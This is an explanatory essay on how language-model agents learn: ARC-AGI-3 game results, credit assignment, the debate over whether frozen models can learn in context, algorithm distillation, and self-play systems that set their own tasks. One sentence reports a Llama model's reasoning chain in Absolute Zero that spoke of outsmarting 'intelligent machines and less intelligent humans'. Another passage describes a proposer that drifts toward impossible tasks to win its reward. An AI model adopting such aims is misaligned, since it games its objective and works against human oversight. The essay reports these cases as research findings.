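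A harness can also supply strategy. In March, researchers hired by the ARC Prize Foundation built harnesses around three public games and then tested them on others. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the testers report them.

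Scores also depend on the form of the observations. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. The text versions aren't exact copies, since some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout, and the public games are the easier ones. Still, the low scores in March clearly understated how well models could discover rules. Short strings are easier to interpret than a grid of 4,096 cells and take up much less of the model's memory.

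### How Astra learned the games

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI because it thought a model would need far more trial and error. Instead, frontier models tended either not to understand a game at all or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

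In the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in its own compact notation, recording the positions of objects, what each control did, and the order of its planned moves. In another test, where it could also run code, it built programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. DreamerV3 had to learn a model of Minecraft by adjusting weights over millions of steps, whereas Astra could write down a model of a game while playing it. Minecraft is far more complicated than these games, though.

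None of this shows how Astra acquired the ability. Developers could have trained their models on thousands of similar games, and *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something similar happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. It reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. ARC-AGI-3's designers made the private games different from the public ones, so memorising solutions is useless, but a model can still practise the general skill of solving small grid games.

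The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence of such practice. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making any moves, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

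High scores have since become common among the leading laboratories. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. The table doesn't specify the harness, and its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so these scores shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Many other models score far lower, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

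The games show that some models can discover rules and goals by acting in small environments. Each game is deterministic and has a fixed goal, and people usually finish it within minutes. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Longer games

Commercial games last much longer. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes people dozens of hours, with a "vision-only" harness. The term implies that the model worked from images of the screen instead of data extracted from the game's memory. A public stream showed the run, but OpenAI doesn't say how many actions or restarts it took.

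The run is good evidence that a model can pursue a goal over a very long horizon. It is weaker evidence of exploration, because FireRed came out in 2004 and there are many guides to it online. Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended, is a better test of how the model plays an unfamiliar game. The model beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges using a general-purpose tool for controlling a computer. However, the game is a sequel, so much of what people had written about the first one probably still applied.

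### Which turn made the difference?

In all these games, the models learned by adding to their input, without changing their weights. To update the weights from practice, developers need to know which of an agent's many actions to reinforce. This problem, called credit assignment, gets harder as the number of turns grows.

Suppose an attempt lasts 50 turns, each turn earns a point half the time, and one particular choice adds a point to the total. The other 49 turns make the total vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which hides the effect of that choice. To measure the effect with a standard error of half a point, a training program needs about 100 attempts with the choice and 100 without it. If attempts lasted only five turns, eight of each would be enough.

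One easy improvement is to credit an action only with the rewards that come after it, since it can't have affected earlier ones. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end. Another improvement is to compare actions taken in the same situation. Suppose that in eight attempts at the key-and-lamp game, the player reaches the locked door without the key. In four of them, the player goes back for the key and wins three times. In the other four, the player keeps trying the door and wins once. The average success rate from that point is 50%, so going back gets an advantage of +0.25 and trying the door gets −0.25, whatever the player did earlier.

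This comparison needs several attempts that pass through the same situation. Attempts at a text game with two rooms often will, but two long web sessions may have no page in common. When attempts don't overlap, developers have to be able to reset the environment to a chosen state.

### Learning from consequences without a reward

At first, Zhang and colleagues avoid credit assignment by not using rewards. They start with an expert's recorded actions. For each situation the expert faced, the model proposes several other actions, and the researchers carry these out and record what happens. If the expert booked a flight for a valid date, the model might try an invalid one and get an error message. The researchers call the results "early experience" and use them in two ways.

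In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the result of each action, using the ordinary next-token loss. It then trains on the expert's actions as in behaviour cloning. If $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $s'$ the result, the first stage minimises

$$L = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

The same weights predict results and choose actions, so what the model learns about the environment can improve its choices.

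In self-reflection, the model receives the results of both the expert's action and its own, and explains why the expert's was better. It is then trained to produce this explanation followed by the expert's action. In a shopping task, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt is the right colour but exceeds the $20 budget.

Both methods are entirely supervised. Zhang and colleagues tried them in eight environments, using three instruction-tuned models with three to eight billion weights, and both beat behaviour cloning in every case. These are some of the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

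| Environment | Behaviour cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (varied websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

World modelling helped most where the environment responded predictably, as in WebShop. Self-reflection helped more with plans that had to meet many constraints. On the most realistic websites, the agents still failed more than nine times out of ten.

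A comparison with STaR suggests that the improvement comes from the environment and not just from written reasoning. In STaR, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing the results of any alternatives. Training on these explanations, which can contain invented facts, lowered its success rate on WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0%. Self-reflection, which used real results, raised the rate from 47.3% to 58.2%.

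Early experience also reduced the need for expert demonstrations. On WebShop, the methods did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than behaviour cloning did with all of them. On ALFWorld, they needed half of the demonstrations to do better than behaviour cloning with the full set.

The procedure isn't yet bootstrapping from experience. The starting model proposes all the alternative actions, and the researchers collect the results only once, so the improved model is never used to gather new data. The model also goes only one step away from the expert's path, so its training data includes what follows a mistake but no examples of how to recover, which DAgger's expert would have provided. And the researchers have to return the environment to each of the expert's situations to try the alternatives, which is easy in a simulated shop but not in a real one.

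### Reinforcement learning from a better start

Zhang and colleagues then continued training with GRPO on WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA, a task in which the model searches for information to answer questions. They used the same settings and number of steps for every starting checkpoint. Models first trained with early experience ended with higher scores than those first trained with behaviour cloning. Their lead grew during reinforcement learning on ALFWorld and shrank in other cases, but it never reversed.

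The researchers describe this as a higher ceiling, but comparing models after equal numbers of steps can't show whether one has a higher ceiling or is just progressing faster. Khatri and colleagues had to fit curves to much longer runs to tell the two apart. With more training, a model that began with behaviour cloning might still catch up.

Reinforcement learning without any supervised stage gave the worst results on all three tasks and was unstable. On WebShop, poor coverage is a likely cause, since the instruction-tuned models succeeded in less than 1% of attempts before training. Poor coverage explains less of the result on ALFWorld, where the models began with success rates of 9% to 25%. Even at 9%, about three-quarters of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success for GRPO to reinforce.

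The researchers also tested the supervised checkpoints under conditions that differed from training. With behaviour cloning, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate fell from 80.5% on familiar ALFWorld tasks to 63.3% on unfamiliar ones. With world modelling, it fell only from 85.9% to 78.1%, so learning how the environment responds helped more in new situations than in familiar ones. But in a test of tool use where tools or necessary details were missing, or the input was very long, the same model succeeded only 6.7% of the time with behaviour cloning and 8.0% with self-reflection.

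Even the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks take place in the same kind of simulated household as the familiar ones. These tests also came before the reinforcement learning stage, so they can't show whether the further gains from that stage carry over to new situations.

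## Can a model with fixed weights learn as it acts?

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games with its weights fixed, by keeping its discoveries in its input. People finish those games in minutes, but they keep learning a new profession for years. Much of the field hopes that a model with fixed weights can do something similar if it has enough room for notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) observes that researchers largely treat continual learning (learning that goes on throughout a system's use) as a problem of managing context.

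Steven Byrnes thinks no amount of context will be enough. He has defended this view in long exchanges with other researchers, and a few experiments are directly relevant to it.

### What an imitator would have to copy

Byrnes's argument involves two learning algorithms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a deep Q-network learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, starting from random weights. A transformer trains on the record of the whole process to predict each move from the moves before it. Its developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

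To copy how the Q-network learned, and not just how it had learned to play, the transformer would have to keep improving as the Q-network would have. The Q-network improved by changing its weights, but the transformer's weights are frozen, so it can change only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could search every possible program and eventually find the Q-network's learning algorithm. But a transformer is limited to what transformers can compute, and he doubts that this includes running a different network, with its own design and update rule, for a million steps. In his view, the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm has learned after a million steps is to run it for a million steps, which is no longer imitation.

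He accepts that models learn in context, that activations can reproduce a few steps of weight updates, and that future models might match what a group of human geniuses could work out in a minute. He doubts that they could match what the same group could work out in 100 years, when each new concept builds on other new concepts. He also applies the argument to models trained by reinforcement learning, since their weights are also fixed once people start using them.

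### Two tests

Byrnes proposed a chess test to pin down the disagreement. Developers train AlphaZero by self-play until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop. They train a transformer on any records from that process, including snapshots of AlphaZero at every strength. Then they freeze the transformer's weights and test whether it can continue improving to 3500 by inference alone. A player rated 2500 would score about 0.3% of the points against one rated 3500. Byrnes feels "very strongly" that no frozen model would reach 3500.

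To measure learning, the test should also fix the amount of computation per move and check whether the model's rating rises from game to game. Otherwise, a frozen model might gain 1,000 points just by searching longer before each move, without improving from one game to the next. AlphaGo Zero's finished network was over 2,000 points stronger with search than without it.

In the other test, developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then put several textbooks on the subject in its input. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail on tricky questions that the books don't directly answer, and couldn't develop the subject further. The concepts build on one another, so a reader who doesn't understand what a matrix does can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors.

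According to Byrnes, nobody has run this experiment. It would also be hard to interpret, because removing everything that depends on linear algebra would remove much of physics, statistics and computer science. A model might then fail only because it had too little practice with mathematics.

### Could better imitation include learning?

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher who has proposed building safe AI by imitating humans, replied that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human must learn too. He thinks that current models fail because they imitate faithfully only over short spans, and that developers should keep the same objective and make it work over longer spans.

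Byrnes answered that the same reasoning would apply to AlphaZero. A model imitating AlphaZero's learning would have to reproduce, within its own computation, the tree search, the scoring of finished games and the gradient steps on a network with about 30 million weights. Wyeth still expects that future imitation learning could pass the chess test, but he adds that the model would need the same simulator as AlphaZero and have to play about as many games.

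By 2026 Wyeth and Byrnes disagreed less. Wyeth explained that his imitator might actually update its weights during use, and that it would learn how to do so by imitation. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle. Imitation can identify the teacher's learning algorithm if someone has already written down a family of algorithms that includes it. But he noted that even ambitious searches over learning algorithms have covered only about 100 bits' worth of choices, far less than the code of a real one contains, so somebody would still have to design most of the algorithm. None of this contradicts Byrnes's claim about frozen models, but the claim matters less because Wyeth's plan doesn't require the weights to stay frozen.

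The pseudonymous writer gwern argued that Byrnes overestimates how hard it is to put search into a neural network, because a language model could write out the search as text. A Go board has 361 points. With one token for each point and one for its estimated value, a position takes 722 tokens. The model could write out the positions after its 14 most promising moves and after the 14 best replies to each. Those 210 positions would take about 152,000 tokens, which fits in a 200,000-token context. The model would then work backwards, using the later positions to correct its estimate for each first move, and write out the original position with the improved estimates.

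In gwern's scheme, a training step then updates the weights so that the model predicts the improved estimates directly. Byrnes said he didn't particularly disagree with this, since he had argued only that something has to update the weights. Without the training step, the improved estimates would drop out of the context within a few moves, and the model would start the next game with the same judgement as before. So gwern's proposal is a good argument that developers don't need separate code for tree search, but it doesn't show that a model can learn without weight updates.

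### Notes and stored activations

Other commenters argued that written notes can substitute for updating the weights. After a long search for a bug, a model could write down where to look first next time. It also keeps a cache of activations for everything in its context, and one commenter argued that this cache affects the next token much as updated weights would.

Byrnes replied that notes help only a reader who can already understand them. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of 1,000 textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man looks up a safety limit for pulsed lasers but doesn't know what a laser is. He would need years of study, which would change his brain, before the database became useful. A frozen model, Byrnes says, reads its notes "with fresh eyes" each time it produces a token.

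This objection depends on how a transformer processes text. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, which the cache stores. Information never flows down the stack, so a result from layer 40 can influence layer 41 at a later token, but not layer 3.

A model with 100 layers can chain together at most 100 dependent steps while reading a textbook, however long the book is. If understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and then matrix multiplication, and each takes many layers, the model may run out of layers. One commenter pointed out that this limit comes from the transformer's design and applies however developers train the model.

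Generating text removes the limit on depth, because the token chosen at the top of the stack goes back in at the bottom. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, it can carry out up to a million dependent steps. However, very little information passes from one token to the next by this route. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

If a layer's output for one token consists of 10,000 16-bit numbers, it holds 160,000 bits. At 16.6 bits per token, the model would need about 9,600 tokens to write it out exactly. Writing out all 30 million weights of AlphaZero's network at the same precision would take about 29 million tokens. Readable prose carries much less than 16.6 bits per token, because most of it is predictable.

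A learner rarely needs to pass on everything it has learned. A note that the blue key opens the north door takes about ten tokens and may save an hour. Astra's short programs captured most of what mattered in the games it played. Strong chess judgement is probably harder to write down, since AlphaZero acquired it through a very large number of small adjustments to its weights. Notes should therefore work better for knowledge that can be compressed into rules than for knowledge that consists of many small judgements.

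Byrnes doesn't think extra depth helps. He considers a model's written reasoning equivalent to more textbook text, and thinks no text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass through the layers to a model that had never been trained on linear algebra. The commenter who had defended the cache disagreed, arguing that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one fails.

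Neither side has experimental evidence, but "fresh eyes" overstates the problem. At every later token, the higher layers can still use what the model worked out at layer 40 while reading a definition, so only the lower layers start from nothing. Only an experiment like the linear algebra test could show whether those higher layers are enough for a whole new subject.

The same commenter conceded that current models are bad at building on new concepts, but argued that automating AI research may not require much of this, because existing fields supply most of the concepts. Byrnes similarly thinks that a person who had read billions of lines of code could, without learning anything new, do a task that takes a programmer eight hours. If he is right, METR's rising time horizons are weak evidence about whether models can learn on the job.

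The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes a position between the two. It suggests that notes, retrieval and occasional updates to the weights may together be enough, but points out that no context can hold unlimited notes. It also warns against assuming that continual learning is necessary for any particular goal. For example, a language model may learn a new field of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician does and still produce new results in it.

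### Training a transformer on records of learning

The closest published experiment to Byrnes's Breakout example is older than the debate. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained separate reinforcement learning agents on thousands of small tasks. They saved each agent's complete history, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones, and trained a transformer to minimise

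$$L(\theta) = -\sum_n \sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action that agent $n$ took at step $t$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is what it observed, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards before that. This is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that the agent being imitated is still learning. The agent improves over its history, so a model that predicts its next action accurately has to predict actions slightly better than those it has just seen.

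The researchers then froze the transformer and gave it new tasks, starting with an empty history. In Dark Room, the player moves around a nine-by-nine grid, sees only its own position, and earns a reward for reaching a hidden goal. In Dark Key-to-Door, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. In Watermaze, it sees images of a three-dimensional pool and has to find a hidden platform.

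The frozen model improved from one episode to the next in all three environments. On the grids it matched RL², a system trained to adapt with a billion steps of reinforcement learning, and on Watermaze it came within 13% of it. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve. Experts go straight to the goal, so their records contain no examples of searching for it. The frozen model began to improve with a context about one episode long, but needed two to four episodes to become nearly optimal.

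The model did improve without weight updates, after training entirely by supervised learning, but it had very little to learn in each new task. Dark Room has 81 possible goals, so identifying the right one takes 6.3 bits. Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 combinations of key and door, or 12.7 bits. One critic pointed out that a simple rule would do well in Dark Room: return to where an earlier episode earned a reward, or wander if none did. A model that follows this rule hasn't learned a general method of learning.

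The same criticism applies less easily to another of Laskin and colleagues' tests, a row of ten slot machines. The odd-numbered machines paid better 95% of the time in training, and the researchers reversed this for the test. A model that had memorised which machines tend to pay would have done badly, but theirs did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had learned from. UCB adds a bonus to the average payout of machines it has rarely tried, then chooses the machine with the highest total. So a frozen transformer can apply a simple learning rule for 100 turns, even when the best choices differ from those in training. However, UCB needs only a count and an average for each machine, far fewer numbers than the millions of weights in a Q-network.

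The transformer also needed fewer attempts than the agents it had learned from, partly because of how the researchers recorded the data. In the grid tasks, 100 copies of an agent played in parallel and pooled their experience, so the record of any one copy shows very fast progress. Keeping only every tenth episode of a single agent's history had a similar effect. Byrnes compares results like this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss, then copying the winning strategy and succeeding in two. The viewer knows how to beat the boss without having become better at learning.

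He proposes a simple test to tell the difference. Researchers would cut off the training histories well before the teacher stops improving, then see whether the student keeps improving past that point. This is a small version of the chess test. Laskin and colleagues trained the teachers until they stopped improving, and the teachers ended up slightly better than the student transformer, so the results don't show whether the student would have gone further than its teachers.

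### In-context learning on more tasks

Decision-Pretrained Transformers, introduced in 2023, are trained without learning histories. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model receives a situation and a shuffled set of past steps from the same task, each with an observation, an action and a reward. It learns to predict what an expert who knows the task would do in that situation.

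This can produce exploration even though nothing in the training rewards it. Suppose the treasure is behind the left door in half of the tasks and the right door in the other half. With no past steps in its context, the model gives each door a probability of 50%, so sampling an action means guessing a door and trying it. If the left door is empty, that result enters the context, and the model chooses the right door next time. Statisticians call this posterior sampling. Polubarov and colleagues found signs of it in their model, whose choice of actions narrowed steadily as they gave it more past steps, up to 500.

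However, copying an informed expert doesn't teach a model to look for information the expert already has. If a sign at the back of the room shows which door is correct, an expert who already knows would never walk over to read it, so the training data contain no examples of doing so. The model would guess at a door instead, which is harmless if it can try again but not if the wrong door ends the game for good.

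Polubarov and colleagues trained the largest of these systems. It has 928 million weights and learned from 710 million recorded steps in 209 tasks, including robot walking, driving and heating buildings. Its predecessor, *Vintix* (2025), used Algorithm Distillation and showed early signs of correcting itself on its training tasks and adapting to variations of them. The researchers tested the new model on 46 tasks it had not trained on, using a scale where random play gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 100.

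With 2,500 steps of expert play in its input, the model scored 102 on new driving tasks, 92 on one group of building-energy tasks and 78 on another. When it started with an empty context and relied on its own experience, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains and worse in the other two, which involve manipulating objects with robot arms or hands.

The equal scores could mean that the model explored well, or that the new tasks were so similar to the old ones that it had little to find out. On the training tasks in four domains, it came close to the demonstrator's level in its first episode, before it had gathered much experience, which means much of its skill there was already in the weights. Polubarov and colleagues say that the model's ability to explore remains limited. It also can't act in a new domain, because each group of tasks has its own input and output layers.

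The developers of OmniRL, another recent system, aimed for more variety. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), they trained it on a very large number of artificial decision problems with random rules and rewards, and it adapts to new ones through its context alone. A commenter in the debate with Byrnes reported that OmniRL can also learn standard benchmark tasks unlike anything in its training, but doesn't outperform agents trained on those tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning. It works only when the situations and actions come from fixed lists.

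The distance between training and test tasks varies a lot. The row for Decision-Pretrained Transformers comes from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), which follows the split used in the original work:

| System | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation, slot machines | odd-numbered machines usually pay better | even-numbered machines usually pay better |
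| Algorithm Distillation, Key-to-Door | fewer than 2,000 of 6,561 placements | mostly unseen placements in the same grid |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformers, navigation | 80 of 100 goals | the other 20 goals |
| Vintix II | 209 tasks in ten domains | 46 other tasks in the same ten domains |
| OmniRL | random artificial problems | standard benchmark tasks |

OmniRL is the best evidence that in-context learning can carry over to a different kind of task. None of these results shows a frozen model discovering a strategy better than any in its training data, something Byrnes says real reinforcement learning algorithms do routinely. Researchers may not have looked for this, since scoring a model relative to its demonstrator mainly measures how closely the model matches the demonstrator.

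These systems are also tiny compared with frontier language models, which start with far more knowledge and can write notes. The ARC-AGI-3 games Astra played had more varied rules than anything in the table, but we don't know its training data, so we can't say how different the games were from it.

### Changing the weights during use

Developers can also let the weights change while the model works, using test-time training, which takes gradient steps on the model's input. In the simplest version, the model reads a long text through a short window and is trained on each passage as it reads, so the passage has already changed the weights by the time it leaves the window. A more elaborate version trains the model in advance so that these updates help it as much as possible.

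These methods give a model a longer memory, but they may not help it learn from its mistakes. One commenter on continual learning points out that developers train such systems mostly on books and other long documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. Until developers train them on examples of this process, nobody can tell what these designs can do.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a document takes many steps. Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, replaces them with a single prediction. A second network reads the document and directly outputs a small add-on to the model's weights, approximating what fine-tuning would have produced. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a typical add-on consists of two thin matrices with eight columns or rows each:

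$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536 \text{ numbers}$$

That is 0.4% of the size of the full matrix. At 16 bits per number, it can still hold as much information as 63,000 tokens could theoretically carry, and a model has many such matrices. This partly avoids the limit on how much information written notes can carry. Doc-to-LoRA shows that a trained network can write weight updates for another network almost instantly. Byrnes calls such ideas "cool" but doesn't count them as real continual learning, which for him means building new understanding, not just storing information.

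Self-edited fine-tuning gives a model some control over what it learns. SEAL, a system from MIT, has a language model write its own training examples from new material, then fine-tunes the model on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the examples that improve the model's performance after the update. A related method, context distillation, trains a model to respond as if a given text were still in its input after the text is removed. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes context distillation as an effective way to move skills from the context into the weights.

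Some developers already update their models between releases, using data from how people use them. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has bootstrapped its commercial Composer model from experience by training it on records of users' sessions, with updates as often as every five hours.

Updating a model's weights, unlike writing notes, can make it forget what it learned earlier. The same essay argues that this has become less serious because large pretrained models forget less than the small networks in earlier research. It describes the main obstacles as practical, such as the cost of updating a model frequently or keeping a different version for each user.

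If one of these methods let a model keep learning for years, Byrnes would credit the update loop that someone designed rather than imitation. Imitation would still have supplied the starting point, as it did for the Minecraft agents.

Doc-to-LoRA blurs this division because a trained network produces the update. A commenter asked whether developers could train such a network on the weight changes of thousands of real learners and then apply its updates repeatedly. If that worked, the update rule itself would be learned by imitation, which is close to what Byrnes rules out in the title of his essay. His point about frozen weights would still hold.

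People at the leading companies have been optimistic about continual learning. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says there is "some evidence" that it is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicts a satisfying solution in 2026. Wyeth now leans towards betting that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, will be enough. Byrnes agrees that such training would count as a real learning algorithm, but he doubts that language models could use it without outside help to invent useful new concepts and get them into their own weights.

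## Can a model set its own tasks and dispense with human data?

A model that keeps updating its weights still needs problems to practise on, and in most experiments so far, people chose them. A fixed set of problems gradually stops being useful as the model improves. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, only 15% of its groups of 16 attempts contain a failure, and at 99.9% only 1.6% do. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from the other groups because every attempt in them succeeds.

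AlphaZero avoided this because its opponent was a copy of itself and improved as fast as it did. Several research groups have tried to get a similar effect by having language models write their own problems.

### How a model writes its own exercises

Most of these systems have a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. They can be two separate models or one model with two prompts. A typical round has four steps:

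1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks, and a program discards the malformed ones.
2. The solver attempts each task several times.
3. A verifier scores the attempts.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the solver's successful attempts more likely, and makes the proposer more likely to write tasks of a useful difficulty.

A simple calculation shows which difficulty is useful. Suppose a single adjustable number $\theta$ determines the solver's success rate $p$ on a task through the standard S-shaped curve $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then

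$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p\,(1-p)$$

A small change in $\theta$ changes the success rate $p$ most when $p$ is one half, where the slope is 0.25. At a success rate of 1%, the slope is about 25 times smaller. This is why some systems reward the proposer most for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time.

A success rate of one half doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. If the proposer sets the task of guessing a coin toss, the solver will be right half the time however long it trains.

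### Python as the judge

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used small programs as tasks so that Python could check the answers. They started from base models, mainly two versions of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights, one general and one specialised in code. Each model set its own tasks and solved them.

Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program reverses a word, so that "lamp" becomes "pmal". The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces the output, or write the program from a few examples and a short description. In the last case, Python also tests the program on examples the solver hasn't seen, so a program that just lists the visible answers fails.

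The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the correct output, so the proposer can set questions that it couldn't answer itself. Python also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because a program with random behaviour has no single right answer.

The researchers gave the system one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the code model's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although it had practised no mathematics problems. Its combined average of 50.4 beat the 48.6 of the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 mathematics problems chosen by people. The comparison model still scored higher on mathematics, with an average of 41.6.

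The general model's combined average rose from 39.8 to 46.8. The instruction-tuned version released by Qwen's developers scored 46.7, so training on self-set tasks improved the base model about as much as ordinary further training did. Zhao and colleagues scored only one answer per problem, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, so we can't tell from their results whether the gain came from sharpening or expansion.

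Larger models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a code model with three billion parameters, 10.2 for seven billion and 13.2 for fourteen billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the others kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting model, gained only 3.2 points. One of its chains of reasoning described outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which the researchers cite as a reason for human oversight of such systems.

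Training the proposer made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only as a solver and prompted it for new tasks, the general model still reached 45.4. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having many varied tasks with correct answers, rather than from learning which tasks to set. The proposer's reward may partly explain this. It is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds, so it is highest for tasks the solver only occasionally solves.

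### Without an answer key

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) removed the outside judge as well. It starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver. In each round, the researchers trained the proposer to write questions to which the solver gave conflicting answers. They then trained the solver on a selection of these questions, treating its most common answer to each as correct.

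*R-Zero* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests after three rounds. On their project page, Huang and colleagues report that training on mathematics also raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on general reasoning tests by 3.81 points.

But the majority answers became less accurate as the questions got harder. VentureBeat reports that 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third, as judged by a stronger model. This is hard to avoid, because the method selects questions to which the solver gives inconsistent answers, and a majority vote tends to be least reliable on those. *Absolute Zero* doesn't have this problem because it checks answers by running Python, which is just as accurate on harder programs.

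The questions can also become repetitive. *R-Diverse* attributes the fading gains in systems like R-Zero to questions that look varied but share the same underlying patterns. Checking for repeats within a batch doesn't prevent this, because the proposer can repeat patterns from earlier rounds. The check may also miss questions that look different but require the same equation, such as one about two trains and one about two water pipes.

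Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, nothing but a prompt naming the topic. For arithmetic and algebra, the judge was a majority vote over four answers. For programming, they used the code version of the model, and the proposer wrote five tests to go with each problem. As a control, they ran the mathematics training with a reward for correct formatting only:

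| Test | Before | Reward for format only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| Programming | 32.0% | not tested | 39.1% |

The control accounts for only about a fifth of the gain in multiplication but about 70% of the gain in algebra. The final scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers report the best test result from each run's 100 training steps. As in *Absolute Zero*, an untrained proposer did nearly as well as a trained one, reaching 93.4% in multiplication and 56.3% in algebra. Writing all the questions in advance worked worse, because the questions were less varied.

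A majority vote can also reinforce a shared mistake. In one example in the paper, the solver has to calculate 384 ÷ 104 + 343 − 111. It rounds 3.69 down to 3 and answers 235, but the result is about 235.7. If most of its attempts round down this way, training rewards the error.

### When the proposer wins by asking the impossible

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to open-ended instructions, which have no right answer to check. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people would prefer. So human judgements still shaped the training, even though people wrote none of the tasks.

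In the simplest version, the game is zero-sum, so the proposer loses whatever the solver gains. The table compares this reward with the proposer's rewards in the other systems, leaving out penalties for bad formatting or repetition. The reward shown for Language Self-Play applies if the judge gives each response 1 or 0. R-Zero's success rate is the share of attempts that match the majority answer.

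| Solver's success rate | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Self-Questioning | Language Self-Play (zero-sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the zero-sum game, the proposer scores highest by setting tasks that nobody can do. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this, but the published examples still drift toward impossible tasks. After 500 iterations, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters.

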